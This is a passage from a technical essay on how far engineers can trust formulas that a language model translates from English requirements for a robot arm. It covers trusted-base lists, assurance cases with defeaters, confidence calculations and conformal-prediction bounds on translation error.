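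A reader who wants to trust the result all the way back to the sentence then has to trust three more things:

- **The grammar rules.** An auditor can compare them with a fixed set from linguistics. Bad rules do occur: Gordon and Matskevich (2023), in *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications*, point to an earlier system that reads "not yellow or blue" as "either not yellow, or blue".
- **The form of the dictionary.** Each word's meaning has to fit its grammatical role, which the proof assistant checks automatically. When they copied entries from a published dictionary for temporal logic, it rejected some of them. One kind of mistake was a word whose role called for two arguments but whose meaning accepted only one.
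- **The definitions.** Somebody could define "monotone" so that it is true of every function, and every claim that a function is monotone would then be easy to prove. The derivation records the definition, but only a person who reads it will notice.

A sentence can also be ambiguous. "Every child ate a pizza" can mean one pizza each or one shared pizza, and both readings follow the rules. A program can search for every possible reading and prompt the author to rephrase.

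For the arm, the choice between "until" and "weak until" would be an entry in the dictionary. An engineer could make that choice once for all the plant's requirements, whereas a language model may translate the word differently each time. But a wrong entry would cause every requirement that uses the word to be mistranslated.

The grammar also accepts only part of English. Gordon and Matskevich tested it on ten formal statements from a textbook on verified algorithms. Seven had an English version in the book. The grammar accepted four of these word for word, and the other three needed rewording. For instance, "insertion maintains sortedness" became "insertion of any natural maintains sortedness". They left out another statement, "multisets in a nested union can be swapped", because they thought most readers wouldn't understand it. Each rewording is a small translation from English to English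 that no kernel checks.

### A short list that misses a bug

OSS-Verify, a project of the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem, avoids English by starting from *fuzz harnesses*, short programs that developers already use to feed random data to a software library and see whether it crashes. OSS-Verify turns each harness into a theorem that the harness does not crash on any input below 64 megabytes, and an AI agent proves the theorem.

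*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lists three items in its trusted base. The harness and the theorem statement must express the intended notion of correctness. The model of the environment must match real processors and the Linux operating system. The proof checker and the platform it runs on must be sound. If these conditions hold, nobody needs to read the proofs, which typically run to about 600,000 lines.

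Lim and colleagues then construct a small library for which this base isn't enough. Its read function limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the amount remaining, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte buffer runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so the theorem is true and its proof is valid despite the bug. The list was accurate, because the harness was its first item. But a user who sees "verified" next to the library's name probably won't ask how many times the harness calls the read function.

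Lim and colleagues studied 29 real libraries, where the harnesses called an average of 22% of the available functions. They had AI agents write broader harnesses from the code and documentation, which raised the average to 89%. This puts a translator back in the trusted base, because the agents have to work out from ordinary prose how programmers may use each function. The researchers reviewed the new harnesses by hand. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which have more than 2,000 functions each, because nobody could properly review a harness of that size.

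### Grading each translation

A list can also record how good the evidence for each item is. Kirsch (2026), in *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers*, does this for chains of translations between formal languages. To answer a question about a C program, Kirsch's system translates it into machine code, then into a language for hardware model checkers, and then into a puzzle for a solver. Each step carries a grade, and the grades fall into four ordered classes:

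1. no guarantee;
2. the same input always gives the same output;
3. the translation is right for every program on which a check has passed;
4. the translation is right for every program it covers.

A route from question to answer takes the class of its weakest step. The check runs the original and the translation and compares them step by step. If the check passes at every step of the route for a particular program, the whole route counts as right for that program, whatever the route's class.

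Kirsch doesn't grade translations from English, but the arm's translator would be in class 2 at best. The check that compares runs is impossible because nobody can run an English sentence. The plant could fix the model's version and settings so that the same sentence always gives the same formula, which is enough for class 2 but doesn't guarantee that the formula means what the sentence means. The whole route from sentence to verdict would then be in class 2 as well, even if every other step were in class 4.

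The grades themselves depend on trust, because somebody has to assign them. Kirsch reports that a step in class 4 had been silently dropping constraints until a test exposed it.

Kirsch's more useful point is that what must be trusted depends on the solver's answer. In one example, the solver checks whether an assertion in a Python function can fail, and reports that it does for x = 4. Kirsch's system then runs the function on 4, and the assertion fails. After this *replay*, bugs in the translators or the solver don't matter, because only the Python interpreter and a little code around it must be trusted. If the solver had reported that no input makes the assertion fail, there would have been nothing to run. That answer would depend on every translation in the chain, and on either a certificate or agreement between independent solvers.

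Mistranslations of the arm's requirement divide the same way. A formula that is too strong produces a counterexample that engineers can replay, though a person still has to compare it with the original sentence. A formula that is too weak produces "no counterexample", which nobody can replay, so the dangerous mistranslations are the ones whose results depend on the whole trusted base being right.

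Kirsch discloses that language models wrote all of the project's code and most of the paper's text, and that no human reviewed either for semantic correctness. A script regenerates the main measurements, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the core theorems. But Lean can't check whether the English explanations match those theorems. A reader who relies on the explanations is therefore trusting an unreviewed translation between mathematics and English.

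### What the list leaves open

A list has advantages over a number. Two engineers who would never agree on a probability can agree that the formula is in the trusted base, and a critic can show that an item is missing. Kirsch declines to estimate the probability that two independently written translations share a mistake and instead lists the components where that could happen, which is reasonable when nobody has data.

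But the list doesn't show which item is most likely to be wrong. Rushby ranks wrong specifications far above unsound provers, but that ranking comes from experience, not from the list. In Kirsch's system, the interpreter of the original program is almost the only thing left to trust after a replay. Kirsch's interpreter for RISC-V machine code treated a multiplication instruction as an addition, and so did the translator, so the check compared two wrong results and passed. Someone eventually found the error by hand. The interpreter had been in the trusted base all along, listed no differently from the parts that worked.

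People often report the size of a trusted base in lines of code, which is a poor measure of risk. Some of the worst defects were tiny:

- Kirsch's system searched a proof checker's output for the word "VERIFIED". The checker reports failure as "NOT VERIFIED", so every proof passed, good or bad.
- The proof checker drat-trim treats a leading zero as a sign of base 8. It reads 010 as 8, and can find a contradiction between statements about two different variables.
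- Philipp tested a version of a verified checker with two exit calls swapped. It still passed verification, and it printed "verified" for every proof that it rejected.

The arm's formula is only one line long, but it accounted for 99% of the risk in the earlier budget with a 1% translation error rate. Size matters mainly because it limits what people can review, as with OpenSSL.

The list also does not change when an item on it improves. Suppose the plant replaces a translator that gets 5% of its sentences wrong with one that gets 0.5% wrong. The chance of a wrong formula falls tenfold, but the base has the same seven lines and the route is in the same class under Kirsch's rule.

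The plant's manager still has to decide whether people may work beside the arm and which item to spend next week's budget on. An unweighted list of seven items would justify spending one day checking each. In practice, the manager will judge that the formula is more likely to be wrong than the kernel and act on that. This judgment is a rough probability, and others can't challenge it unless someone writes it down.

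## Treating a wrong specification as a defeater in an assurance case

An assurance case is a step-by-step argument from the evidence to the conclusion that the arm is safe. Unlike a list of trusted items, it shows how each item bears on the decision to let people work beside the arm. Technical standards in the car, rail and nuclear industries require one. In an assurance case, a possible mistranslation is a defeater, a recorded reason to doubt one particular step, and nobody has to start by giving it a probability.

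### Claims, evidence and side claims

Bloomfield and Rushby first set out their strict form of assurance case in the manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020). A case consists of *claims* (statements about the system or its surroundings), *evidence* (such as a test report or a proof), and reasoning steps that derive a parent claim from one or more subclaims. A step can also have a *side claim* stating the condition under which the step is valid. If engineers argue that a machine is safe because they have dealt with each of its hazards, the side claim is that they know all the hazards.

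Each step has the logical form

side claim → (subclaims → parent claim)

so the parent claim follows only if the side claim and all the subclaims are true. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, which means that the parent can't be false when the others are true. If the subclaims merely make the parent likely, the argument has a gap, and somebody has to write down what is missing. In "the checker proved the formula, so the arm is safe", the missing statement is that the formula captures the requirement.

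Evidence enters the argument in two stages. The first claim is the measurement, for example that the model checker ran and found no violation. The claim above it is what that result means, namely that the model satisfies the formula. Separating the two claims keeps doubts about the tool apart from doubts about the translation.

### What a defeater attacks

Steve Barrett and colleagues, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, sort defeaters by their target:

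- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. A video of the arm swinging while a technician stands in the cell rebuts the claim that the arm is safe.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Perhaps somebody ran the checker on last month's controller.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the evidence is good.

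The defeater "the formula does not express what was meant" undercuts the step from "proved" to "safe". The proof is still valid, and the arm may still be safe, but the proof is no longer a reason to believe the arm is safe. The general schema for using a proof in an assurance case in the Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) includes a similar undercutting doubt about the model.

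When the engineers write the missing condition down as a side claim, the same objection directly contradicts that claim. This mostly changes how the argument is recorded, but they can then see which sentence needs support.

In Assurance 2.0, a claim can be judged true, false or unsupported. An unanswered defeater makes the claim it targets and every claim above it unsupported. If somebody shows the formula is wrong, the side claim becomes false, but the top claim only becomes unsupported. Calling the top claim false would be a fallacy, because "if the formula is right, the arm is safe" doesn't imply "if the formula is wrong, the arm is unsafe".

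### The case for the robot arm

| Part of the case | Statement |
|---|---|
| Top claim | When a person enters the cell, the arm stops and stays stopped until reset, in the sense the engineers intended |
| Side claim about meaning | The formula captures what the engineers intended |
| Claim about the arm | The real arm satisfies `G(enter -> (stop W reset))` |
| Side claim about the model | Every run of the real arm is also a run of the model |
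| Claim about the model | The model satisfies the formula |
| Evidence | The model checker's report that no run violates the formula |

The argument runs from the bottom of the table to the top. The evidence supports the claim about the model. That claim and the side claim about the model together imply the claim about the arm. The claim about the arm implies the top claim if the formula has the right meaning. The plant's hazard analysis has to show separately that stopping until reset is enough to protect people.

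The defeater "the formula does not say what was meant" targets the side claim about meaning. Bloomfield and Rushby call this an *exact defeater* because it precisely negates that claim, so refuting it establishes the claim. To refute it, the engineers list the ways it could be true and answer each one.

| The formula is wrong because | Example | Evidence that would answer the doubt | Doubt that remains |
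|---|---|---|---|
| it has the wrong operator | `F stop` instead of `stop W reset` | Engineers mark sample runs as acceptable or not before they see the formula, and the formula agrees with every mark | Nobody thought of the run that matters |
| a proposition has the wrong meaning | `enter` is true only while the arm has power | People walk in with the arm in each of its modes, and the log shows `enter` every time | Somebody enters in a way that nobody tried |
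| it omits a condition | A reset counts even if somebody is still inside the cell | Technicians describe each job they do in the cell, and engineers check what the formula allows at each stage | Everyone in the room took the same thing for granted |
| it is vacuous | `enter` is never true in the model | The checker finds a run in which a person enters | The model includes some kinds of entry but not others |

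Suppose the translator's first attempt was `G(enter -> F stop)`. A run in which the arm pauses for one step and starts again satisfies this formula, but an engineer marks the run as unacceptable. This confirms the "wrong operator" defeater and leaves the top claim unsupported, although the model checker made no mistake. The engineers correct the formula, run the proof again and repeat the comparison. They can then keep the defeater in the case as a refuted objection to the new formula, so an assessor with the same worry can see how they dealt with it.

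This argument needs a side claim that the table lists every way the formula could be wrong, but its four rows omit timing errors. If one step of the model lasts ten seconds, even the correct formula may let the arm swing for most of ten seconds after a person walks in. The engineers can add a row for timing, but they can't prove that the longer list is complete. They have to accept that it may not be as a residual doubt, along with whatever they judge small enough in the last column.

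### Confidence after soundness

In Assurance 2.0, assessors first decide whether the argument is *sound*. They must agree that every step is deductive and that the evidence is strong, and they must have refuted every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The standard is *indefeasible* confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the decision. They calculate probabilities only after this, mainly to compare arguments and find weak spots.

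In a report of December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, replaced their earlier way of calculating them. They used to multiply the confidence in all the claims or add up all the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. Either way, confidence fell with every claim that somebody added, so a thorough case scored worse than a thin one. The new formula for each step is

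conf(parent) = k × h(conf(subclaims)) × conf(side claim)

Here k allows for doubt about the inference itself and is normally 1, and h depends on how the subclaims support their parent. The value of h has no effect when there is only one subclaim. In one of their examples, a subclaim at 0.8, a side claim at 0.9 and an inference at 0.95 give 0.684.

When a parent claim has several subclaims, Bloomfield and Rushby consider all the possible reasons the parent might be false and ask what share of them each subclaim eliminates. Their example uses confidences c₁ = 0.9, c₂ = 0.85 and c₃ = 0.8.

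| How the subclaims support the parent | h | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity: they eliminate concerns independently of each other | 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃) | 0.997 |
| Containment: one eliminates everything that the others do | the largest of c₁, c₂, c₃ | 0.9 |
| Partition: each deals with its own share w of the concerns | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | 0.865, for shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Cumulative: each depends on the ones before it | c₁ × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) | 0.761, for conditional probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95 |
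| Sum of doubts: the worst case | c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 2, or 0 if that is negative | 0.55 |

Depending on the row, the same three confidences leave a doubt of anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, so choosing the wrong row can cause a larger error than a poor estimate. When assessors don't know how the subclaims are related, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several rows to see whether the choice matters.

For the arm, the four kinds of mistake partition the doubt about whether the specification matches what was intended. The figures below are invented.

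| Kind of mistake | Share of the concern | Share of it that the evidence eliminates | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong operator | 40% | 95% | 38.0% |
| Wrong proposition | 25% | 90% | 22.5% |
| Missing condition | 30% | 80% | 24.0% |
| Vacuity | 5% | 99% | 4.95% |
| Total | 100% | | 89.45% |

If the engineers are 97% confident that the list is complete, their confidence in the side claim about meaning is 0.8945 × 0.97, or 86.8%. Let us also say that they are 99.9% confident in the model checker's result and 98% confident in the side claim about the model. Then

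conf(top claim) = 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.868 ≈ 85%

A perfect model checker would raise this figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Better interviews with the technicians would raise it to 89% if they eliminated 95% of the concern about missing conditions instead of 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the method for this kind of comparison, which would hold even with fairly large errors in the inputs.

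The figure of 85% is harder to interpret because the calculation starts from complete doubt about the formula and gives credit only for the concerns that the evidence eliminates. If the translator gets only 1% of such sentences wrong, the engineers should start with much less doubt. The method can include the translator's record as a second subclaim under the diversity rule. Doubt about the meaning is then 0.01 × 0.132, or about 0.13%, and confidence in the top claim rises to 97.8%. But the diversity rule applies only if the checks catch the translator's mistakes as often as they catch mistakes in general. If they catch none of them, because the translator errs in the ways that people overlook, the doubt stays at 1%.

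Multiplying by confidence in the side claim can also make extra evidence lower confidence in the parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby combine testing at 95% with an automatic analysis of the code at 90%, and the diversity rule gives 99.5%. They then multiply by 90% confidence that the two methods are independent, which gives 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little in such a case, but the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This happens because multiplication gives the parent claim no chance of being true if the side claim fails, whereas in their own logic a failed side claim only leaves the parent unsupported. It is therefore safer to treat the result as a lower limit. For the arm, multiplication counts every wrong formula as an unsafe arm, although many wrong formulas do no harm.

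The arm's figures also show why assessors should establish soundness before calculating confidence. Suppose nobody had done the vacuity check, so that the evidence eliminated none of that concern. Confidence in the top claim would fall only from 85% to 80%, even though the proof might establish nothing about what the arm does when a person enters. In Assurance 2.0, the open defeater would have stopped the assessment before anyone calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on this order in their reply to Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who showed that many methods of quantifying confidence can give implausible results.

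When one mistake can affect several parts of the argument, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which others. In their example, a wrong specification makes errors more likely in both the program and the *test oracle*, which decides whether each test has passed. In their invented figures, an incorrect system passes its tests 33% of the time. This falls to 13% if the developers start testing only when they are highly confident that tests based on the specification would reveal its errors. A plant that generated its tests from the arm's formula would have the same problem, since a mistranslation would corrupt the tests as well as the proof.

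### Counting the defeaters

In *eliminative argumentation*, the engineers try to refute every reason why the arm might be unsafe, instead of supporting the claim that it is safe. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, bases the method on Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that scientists could establish a theory by ruling out the ways it could be false. The assurance case for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider uses eliminative arguments. Assurance 2.0 also allows them, through exact defeaters, but its main argument is normally a positive one.

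Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by counting resolved defeaters. If engineers have resolved x of a case's y defeaters, they write the confidence as x|y and read it as "x out of y". The arm's case has five defeaters if we include the incomplete list. Only that one is still open, so the confidence is 4|5.

The score 4|5 is called a Baconian probability, but it doesn't mean the formula has an 80% chance of being right. The count gives the vacuity check, which takes a minute, the same weight as all the interviews with technicians. It also depends on how finely the engineers divide their doubts. If they split "wrong operator" into "eventually", "until" and a missing "always", and resolve all three, the score rises from 4|5 to 6|7 although they have learned nothing new. If somebody then notices the problem with ten-second steps, the score drops to 6|8, even though the engineers now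 understand the formula better.

A count of six resolved doubts out of eight shows the manager that two are still open, and the record behind the count identifies them. This is more useful in a meeting than "85%", as long as nobody treats six out of eight as 75% confidence.

Some people think resolving a defeater only restores the confidence an argument had before anyone raised the doubt. Others think a claim that has survived a serious challenge deserves more confidence than one that nobody challenged. For a translated formula, the second view seems right when the challenge could have exposed a real mistake. For example, a formula that rejects the pause-and-restart run has passed a test that `F stop` would have failed.

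### What happened when people tried it

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case for a frontier AI system. The top claim was that deploying the system would not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They focused on one supporting claim, that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This timeline depended on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five days and shutting the system down within one more day.

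Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative probabilities to seven elements of this small fragment, which gave confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in the three stages. Multiplying these, together with 80% for the side claim that no delay occurs between stages, gives an overall confidence of about 17%. Adding up the doubts instead gives a confidence of zero. To reach 95% for the fragment, each of the seven elements would need about 99.3%. They thought this would be extremely hard to justify for a new technology whose users and surroundings keep changing.

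The study predates the new formulas, but they don't help here. Bloomfield and Rushby revisited the three stages and classified them as cumulative, because each depends on the success of the one before. Multiplication is exactly right for a cumulative argument. The figure was low because the inputs were weak and the plan required every stage to work.

By the same arithmetic, if the robot arm's case had seven equally doubtful elements and the plant wanted a total doubt of 10⁻⁴, each element could contribute only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, far less than the doubt that remains after any human review of a formula.

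Barrett and colleagues had no human panel available, so they also had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate some of the probabilities. They liked that other people could reproduce the estimates. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and a model that misread the arm's requirement could easily misjudge the chance that its formula is right. Barrett and colleagues suggested that a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators may be the most realistic goal.

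Working engineers are even more doubtful about quantitative methods. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people with an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. All 19 used some kind of review, 12 used defeaters and 9 used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively and one positively. Some argued that a number with no basis in reality is worse than none, because managers may trust it. The interviewers found participants through their own professional contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

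The engineers who had used defeaters generally valued them. One said that the first attempt revealed about 25 problems that earlier safety cases for the same product had missed, about 12 of them hard to fix. But they also complained that the method has no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. Engineers who list the ways a component can fail do have criteria for deciding when they have finished. The table for the arm also lacks a stopping rule, as the ten-second step showed.

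### Resolving a doubt with fallible checks

A sceptic could object that no defeater about a specification's meaning is ever resolved. Sample runs, walks through the doorway and interviews can all miss a mistake, so the engineers can always doubt the check they used to answer a defeater. Because Assurance 2.0 permits defeaters against defeaters, they could keep raising such doubts indefinitely.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't claim that resolving a defeater brings certainty. They ask how well a piece of evidence E discriminates between a claim C and its negation, and one of their measures is

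log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not C) ]

Suppose the engineers are 90% sure of the arm's formula, and a reviewer approves 95% of right formulas and 50% of wrong ones. An approval is 1.9 times as likely for a right formula as for a wrong one, so it raises their confidence only from 90% to 94.5%. If they instead use a test on sample runs that accepts every right formula and 10% of wrong ones, a pass raises their confidence from 90% to 98.9%. A vacuity check gives no evidence against the mistaken formula `F stop`, which passes it.

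This helps engineers choose between checks, but not decide when to stop. When they mark a defeater "resolved", they are deciding that the remaining doubt is too small to matter. That is reasonable if their evidence would probably have exposed a mistake, and if nobody can name a further check that is practical and likely to find something.

The arm's engineers can mostly resolve the "wrong operator" defeater. The formula has three propositions, so there are 8 possible combinations of true and false at each step and 512 possible runs of three steps. An engineer could judge all of these runs in a few days. Some of them expose `F stop`. None can distinguish "until" from "weak until", which differ only if reset never comes, but a counterexample from the model checker would usually reveal that mistake. Such an exhaustive check is possible only because the formula is tiny. For a specification of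 several thousand lines, "resolved" would mean that some reviewers had looked at it and stopped finding mistakes.

Missing conditions are much harder to settle at any size, because the engineers can't mark a run as unacceptable for violating a condition they haven't thought of. It would be more honest to leave that defeater in the case as a residual doubt than to mark it refuted after a round of interviews.

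### Who decides that a doubt is minor

Assurance 2.0 sorts the risks from residual doubts into four categories. A *significant* risk is above the threshold of concern on its own, so the engineers must eliminate or reduce it. A *minor* risk is below the threshold, but many such risks together could exceed it. A group of minor risks is *manageable* if its total stays below the threshold. *Negligible* risks don't matter even in large numbers. For each doubt they accept, the engineers must show that the chance of having misjudged it, combined with the worst consequence, is small enough.

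For the arm, the worst consequence is a death, so the classification depends almost entirely on the chance that the formula is wrong. The engineers could record the mistranslation in the assurance case without a probability, but they need at least a rough one before they can call the remaining doubt minor. The number of formulas also matters. If a factory has 300 translated requirements, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, each doubt may look minor, but the chance that at least one formula is wrong is about 26%.

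Barrett and colleagues looked in Assurance 2.0 for a procedure for assessing these risks and didn't find one. Their example was circular. The developer would monitor for new kinds of attack because nobody could predict them, but to accept a doubt about the monitoring, the developer had to estimate the risk from those same attacks. The arm is an easier case because the engineers know what a wrong formula could lead to and lack only the probability.

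The developers usually classify a doubt first, and an assessor then reviews their decision. The developers know the system best, but they have a deadline and can save weeks of work by classifying a doubt as minor. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to review the developers' case instead of building their own, although assessors can commission independent analyses. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose job is to attack the case.

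A written record makes a convenient classification easier to challenge. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, warn that poorly documented defeaters let developers game audits and project false confidence. They turned 16 criteria from a review of 46 papers into a standard card that records who raised or dismissed a doubt, the reasons, the remaining risk and the events that should reopen the question. They have tried the card on two example systems but haven't yet tested it with users.

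For the arm's formula, a card could name the engineer who accepted the doubt about missing conditions and list the technicians who took part in the interviews. It could require a new review whenever the plant changes the translator or adds a new kind of job inside the cell, or when staff see the arm move unexpectedly. An assessor who disagreed would then have a specific decision to dispute. But to judge whether "minor" was justified, the assessor would still need to know how often the translator gets sentences like this one wrong.

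## Measuring the translator and bounding its error rate

Engineers can measure how often a translator gets sentences wrong by giving it sentences whose correct formulas they already know and counting the mistakes. This approach treats a mistranslation as an ordinary error, like a defective bolt, and uses data to bound its rate.

An average error rate isn't enough to decide which formulas to accept. If the translator gets one sentence in ten wrong, the plant's engineers still want to know whether the arm's formula is wrong. Several research groups therefore score how doubtful each translation looks and use examples with known answers to set a cutoff for rejecting it. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns such scores into a guarantee.

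### How conformal prediction works

Suppose the plant has 199 old requirements whose correct formulas the engineers already know. These are the *calibration set*. The engineers run the translator ten times on each requirement. The requirement's score is the share of wrong attempts, from 0 (all right) to 1 (all wrong).

Nobody knows the right formula for a new sentence, so its score can't be calculated. But if the sentence is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 200 scores, so there is a 95% chance that it is among the lowest 190.

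The engineers therefore use the 190th lowest calibration score as their threshold. Say it is 0.7. Then, with a probability of at least 95%, no more than seven of ten attempts at the new sentence are wrong, which means that the right formula turns up at least three times. The engineers keep every formula that turns up at least three times, and this *prediction set* contains the right one with a probability of at least 95%. In general, with n calibration examples and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the calibration score in place

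(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

counting from the lowest.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score. If the translator is useless, the threshold rises to 1 and the prediction set includes every possible formula, so it is certain to contain the right one but has no practical value.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change their joint distribution. This holds if all 200 sentences are random draws from the same pool, but fails if the calibration sentences come from a textbook and the new one from a maintenance technician. The 95% is also an average over sentences. A method that succeeds on 99% of short sentences and 80% of long ones meets the target if about four sentences in five are short.

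### Building a formula one piece at a time

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, apply conformal prediction to instructions for robots, such as "Pick up the red box and place it in storage". Their system builds the formula from left to right, and each step adds one operator or one proposition:

1. The system gives GPT-4o the instruction, the robot's skills, the rules for naming propositions and the formula so far, and asks ten times for the next piece.
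2. It discards malformed answers, merges answers with nearly the same meaning, and calculates how often each remaining piece came up.
3. It keeps every piece whose frequency reaches the threshold. If only one piece is left, the system adds it to the formula.
4. If several are left, a second model, DeepSeek v3, answers the same question in the same way. The system keeps only the pieces that are in both models' prediction sets.
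5. If there are still several, a person chooses. If there are none, or the person sees that the right piece is missing, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

In an example with five answers, one is malformed, two name the red box, one names a "red package" and one names a green bottle. The red box has half of the four valid answers, or three quarters once "red package" is merged with it.

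The steps aren't independent, because each question includes the pieces chosen before it. Sundarsingh and colleagues therefore treat a whole instruction, with its full sequence of questions, as one calibration example. Its score is 1 minus the lowest frequency with which either model gave the right piece at any step, so one bad step gives the whole example a bad score.

They tested the system on 1,000 robot tasks that they had paired with formulas. For each target, they did ten runs, each with 200 tasks for calibration and 20 for testing. With a target of 99%, the system translated 99.24% of the test tasks correctly. A person had to choose at only 0.378% of the steps, but because a formula has many steps, 4% of the formulas needed a person at least once. With a target of 95%, the system got 94.44% right without any help from a person. GPT-4o on its own, with the most frequent piece chosen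 at every step, got 87.4% right on a similar sample.

Ten runs of 20 tasks make about 200 test translations, so the 99.24% depends on one or two mistakes. Two mistakes in 200 would be unsurprising even if the true error rate were 3%. The theorem behind the system therefore matters more than the measured rate. It assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, that the number of samples and the rule for merging answers stay fixed, and that the person always chooses the right piece when the system offers it.

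The last assumption is doubtful, given how many mistakes Greenman and colleagues found when people wrote and read temporal logic. If the person chooses wrongly in a quarter of the formulas that need help, that adds 0.04 × 0.25, or one percentage point, to the error rate, which doubles the 1% that the target allows. Without DeepSeek, 36.5% of the formulas needed help, and the same rate of wrong choices would add about nine points. The second model was meant to save people's time, but it also makes the guarantee depend less on their choices being correct.

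Most of the remaining mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote `F(monument_3 & photo) & G(monument_3)`, which requires the robot to be at the monument from the first step. The right formula, `F(monument_3 & photo & G(monument_3))`, requires it to be there only from the moment it takes the picture.

### Accepting or withholding a finished formula

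In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) leave the translator unchanged and combine two scores to decide whether to release the formula it produces.

To compute the *back-translation* score, one model turns the formula back into English without seeing the original sentence, and another rates how well the two sentences agree in logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The score is 1 minus the average rating. In one example, the instruction was that if one condition holds, a second must hold throughout the next 3 to 12 time units. The translator attached the interval to the wrong operator, so the back-translation began "Between 3 and 12 time units from now". The rating for time limits was 40 out of 100, and the score of 0.318 was high enough for the system to withhold the formula.

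For the *self-consistency* score, the translator produces five formulas for the same sentence, and software groups those that are logically equivalent. The score is 1 minus the fraction of formulas in the largest group, so it is 0 if all five are equivalent and 0.8 if no two are.

The final score averages the self-consistency and back-translation scores because they respond to different mistakes. Self-consistency is low when the translator produces inconsistent formulas, but it is perfect when the translator makes the same mistake every time. Back-translation may reveal that repeated mistake. Repeated mistakes are common. On one test set, 37.5% of the translations on which all the samples agreed were wrong.

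Back-translation would probably expose the overly weak formula for the arm, since "the arm eventually stops" clearly differs from "stays stopped until reset". It would be much less useful for telling "until" from "weak until". A natural English version of `stop U reset` is "stays stopped until reset", which matches the requirement word for word. If the translator wrote `U` all five times, both scores would be excellent.

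Next, Wang and colleagues need a threshold. They set a budget α for the *joint risk*, the probability that a translation is both accepted and wrong, counted over all inputs including the rejected ones. They then choose the most generous threshold that satisfies

(number of wrong calibration translations it accepts + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 calibration examples and a budget of 10%, the threshold may accept 19 wrong translations, because 20/201 is just under 10%.

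To prove that this keeps the joint risk within the budget, we pool the 200 calibration translations with the new one and treat each of the 201 in turn as the new case, calculating the threshold from the other 200. We then rank all the wrong translations from least to most doubtful. Any wrong translation after the first 20 has at least 20 wrong ones ahead of it, so a threshold that accepted it would also accept those 20, one more than the rule allows. Therefore, at most 20 of the 201 can be both wrong and accepted when treated as the new case. If the cases are exchangeable, the real new case is equally likely to be any of the 201, so its joint risk is at most 20/201.

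This is an average over possible calibration sets. A plant calibrates only once, and an unlucky set of examples could give it a threshold whose true risk exceeds the budget.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ordinary linear temporal logic (LTL); signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits to the operators; and SpaTiaL, which adds spatial relations such as "inside" and "touching". The acceptance rates below are for a budget of 10% and 600 calibration examples of mixed difficulty.

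| Logic | Translator | Wrong before selection, by difficulty | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL | GPT-5.2 with 20 examples in its prompt | 42% to 55% | 34.7% |
| SpaTiaL | LLaMA-3-8B, trained for the task | 4% to 31% | 88.9% |
| LTL | GPT-5.2 with 20 examples in its prompt | 50% to 65% | none |

The differences come partly from the translators and partly from the scores. A wrong translation had a 92% chance of scoring as more doubtful than a right one on SpaTiaL, but only a 71% chance on STL. Random scores would give 50%.

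On LTL, the system rejected every translation, because translations with equal scores have to be accepted or rejected together and even the least doubtful group contained too many mistakes for the error budget. When Wang and colleagues calibrated each level of difficulty separately, the system had to reject everything only at the lowest level, where formulas have at most two propositions. Those sentences had the highest error rate, and nearly all the mistakes were confused operators or wrong nesting. The arm's requirement has three propositions, so it falls in the middle level, where the system could accept some formulas even though the translator got about half of the sentences wrong.

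Newer models have superseded GPT-5.2, so the error rates in the table may be out of date. The theorem still applies because it holds for any translator.

### Joint risk and the risk after acceptance

When the plant installs a formula, the engineers already know that the system accepted it. They need the probability that an accepted formula is wrong, which is the joint risk divided by the acceptance rate. For STL,

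P(wrong given accepted) = P(accepted and wrong) / P(accepted) ≤ 0.10 / 0.347 ≈ 0.29

Out of 1,000 sentences, the system would accept 347, and up to 100 of those, or about 29%, could be wrong. An engineer who discounted the guarantee by 10% would be using a figure almost three times too small. For SpaTiaL, the corresponding figure is about 11% (0.10 / 0.889), which is much closer to 10%.

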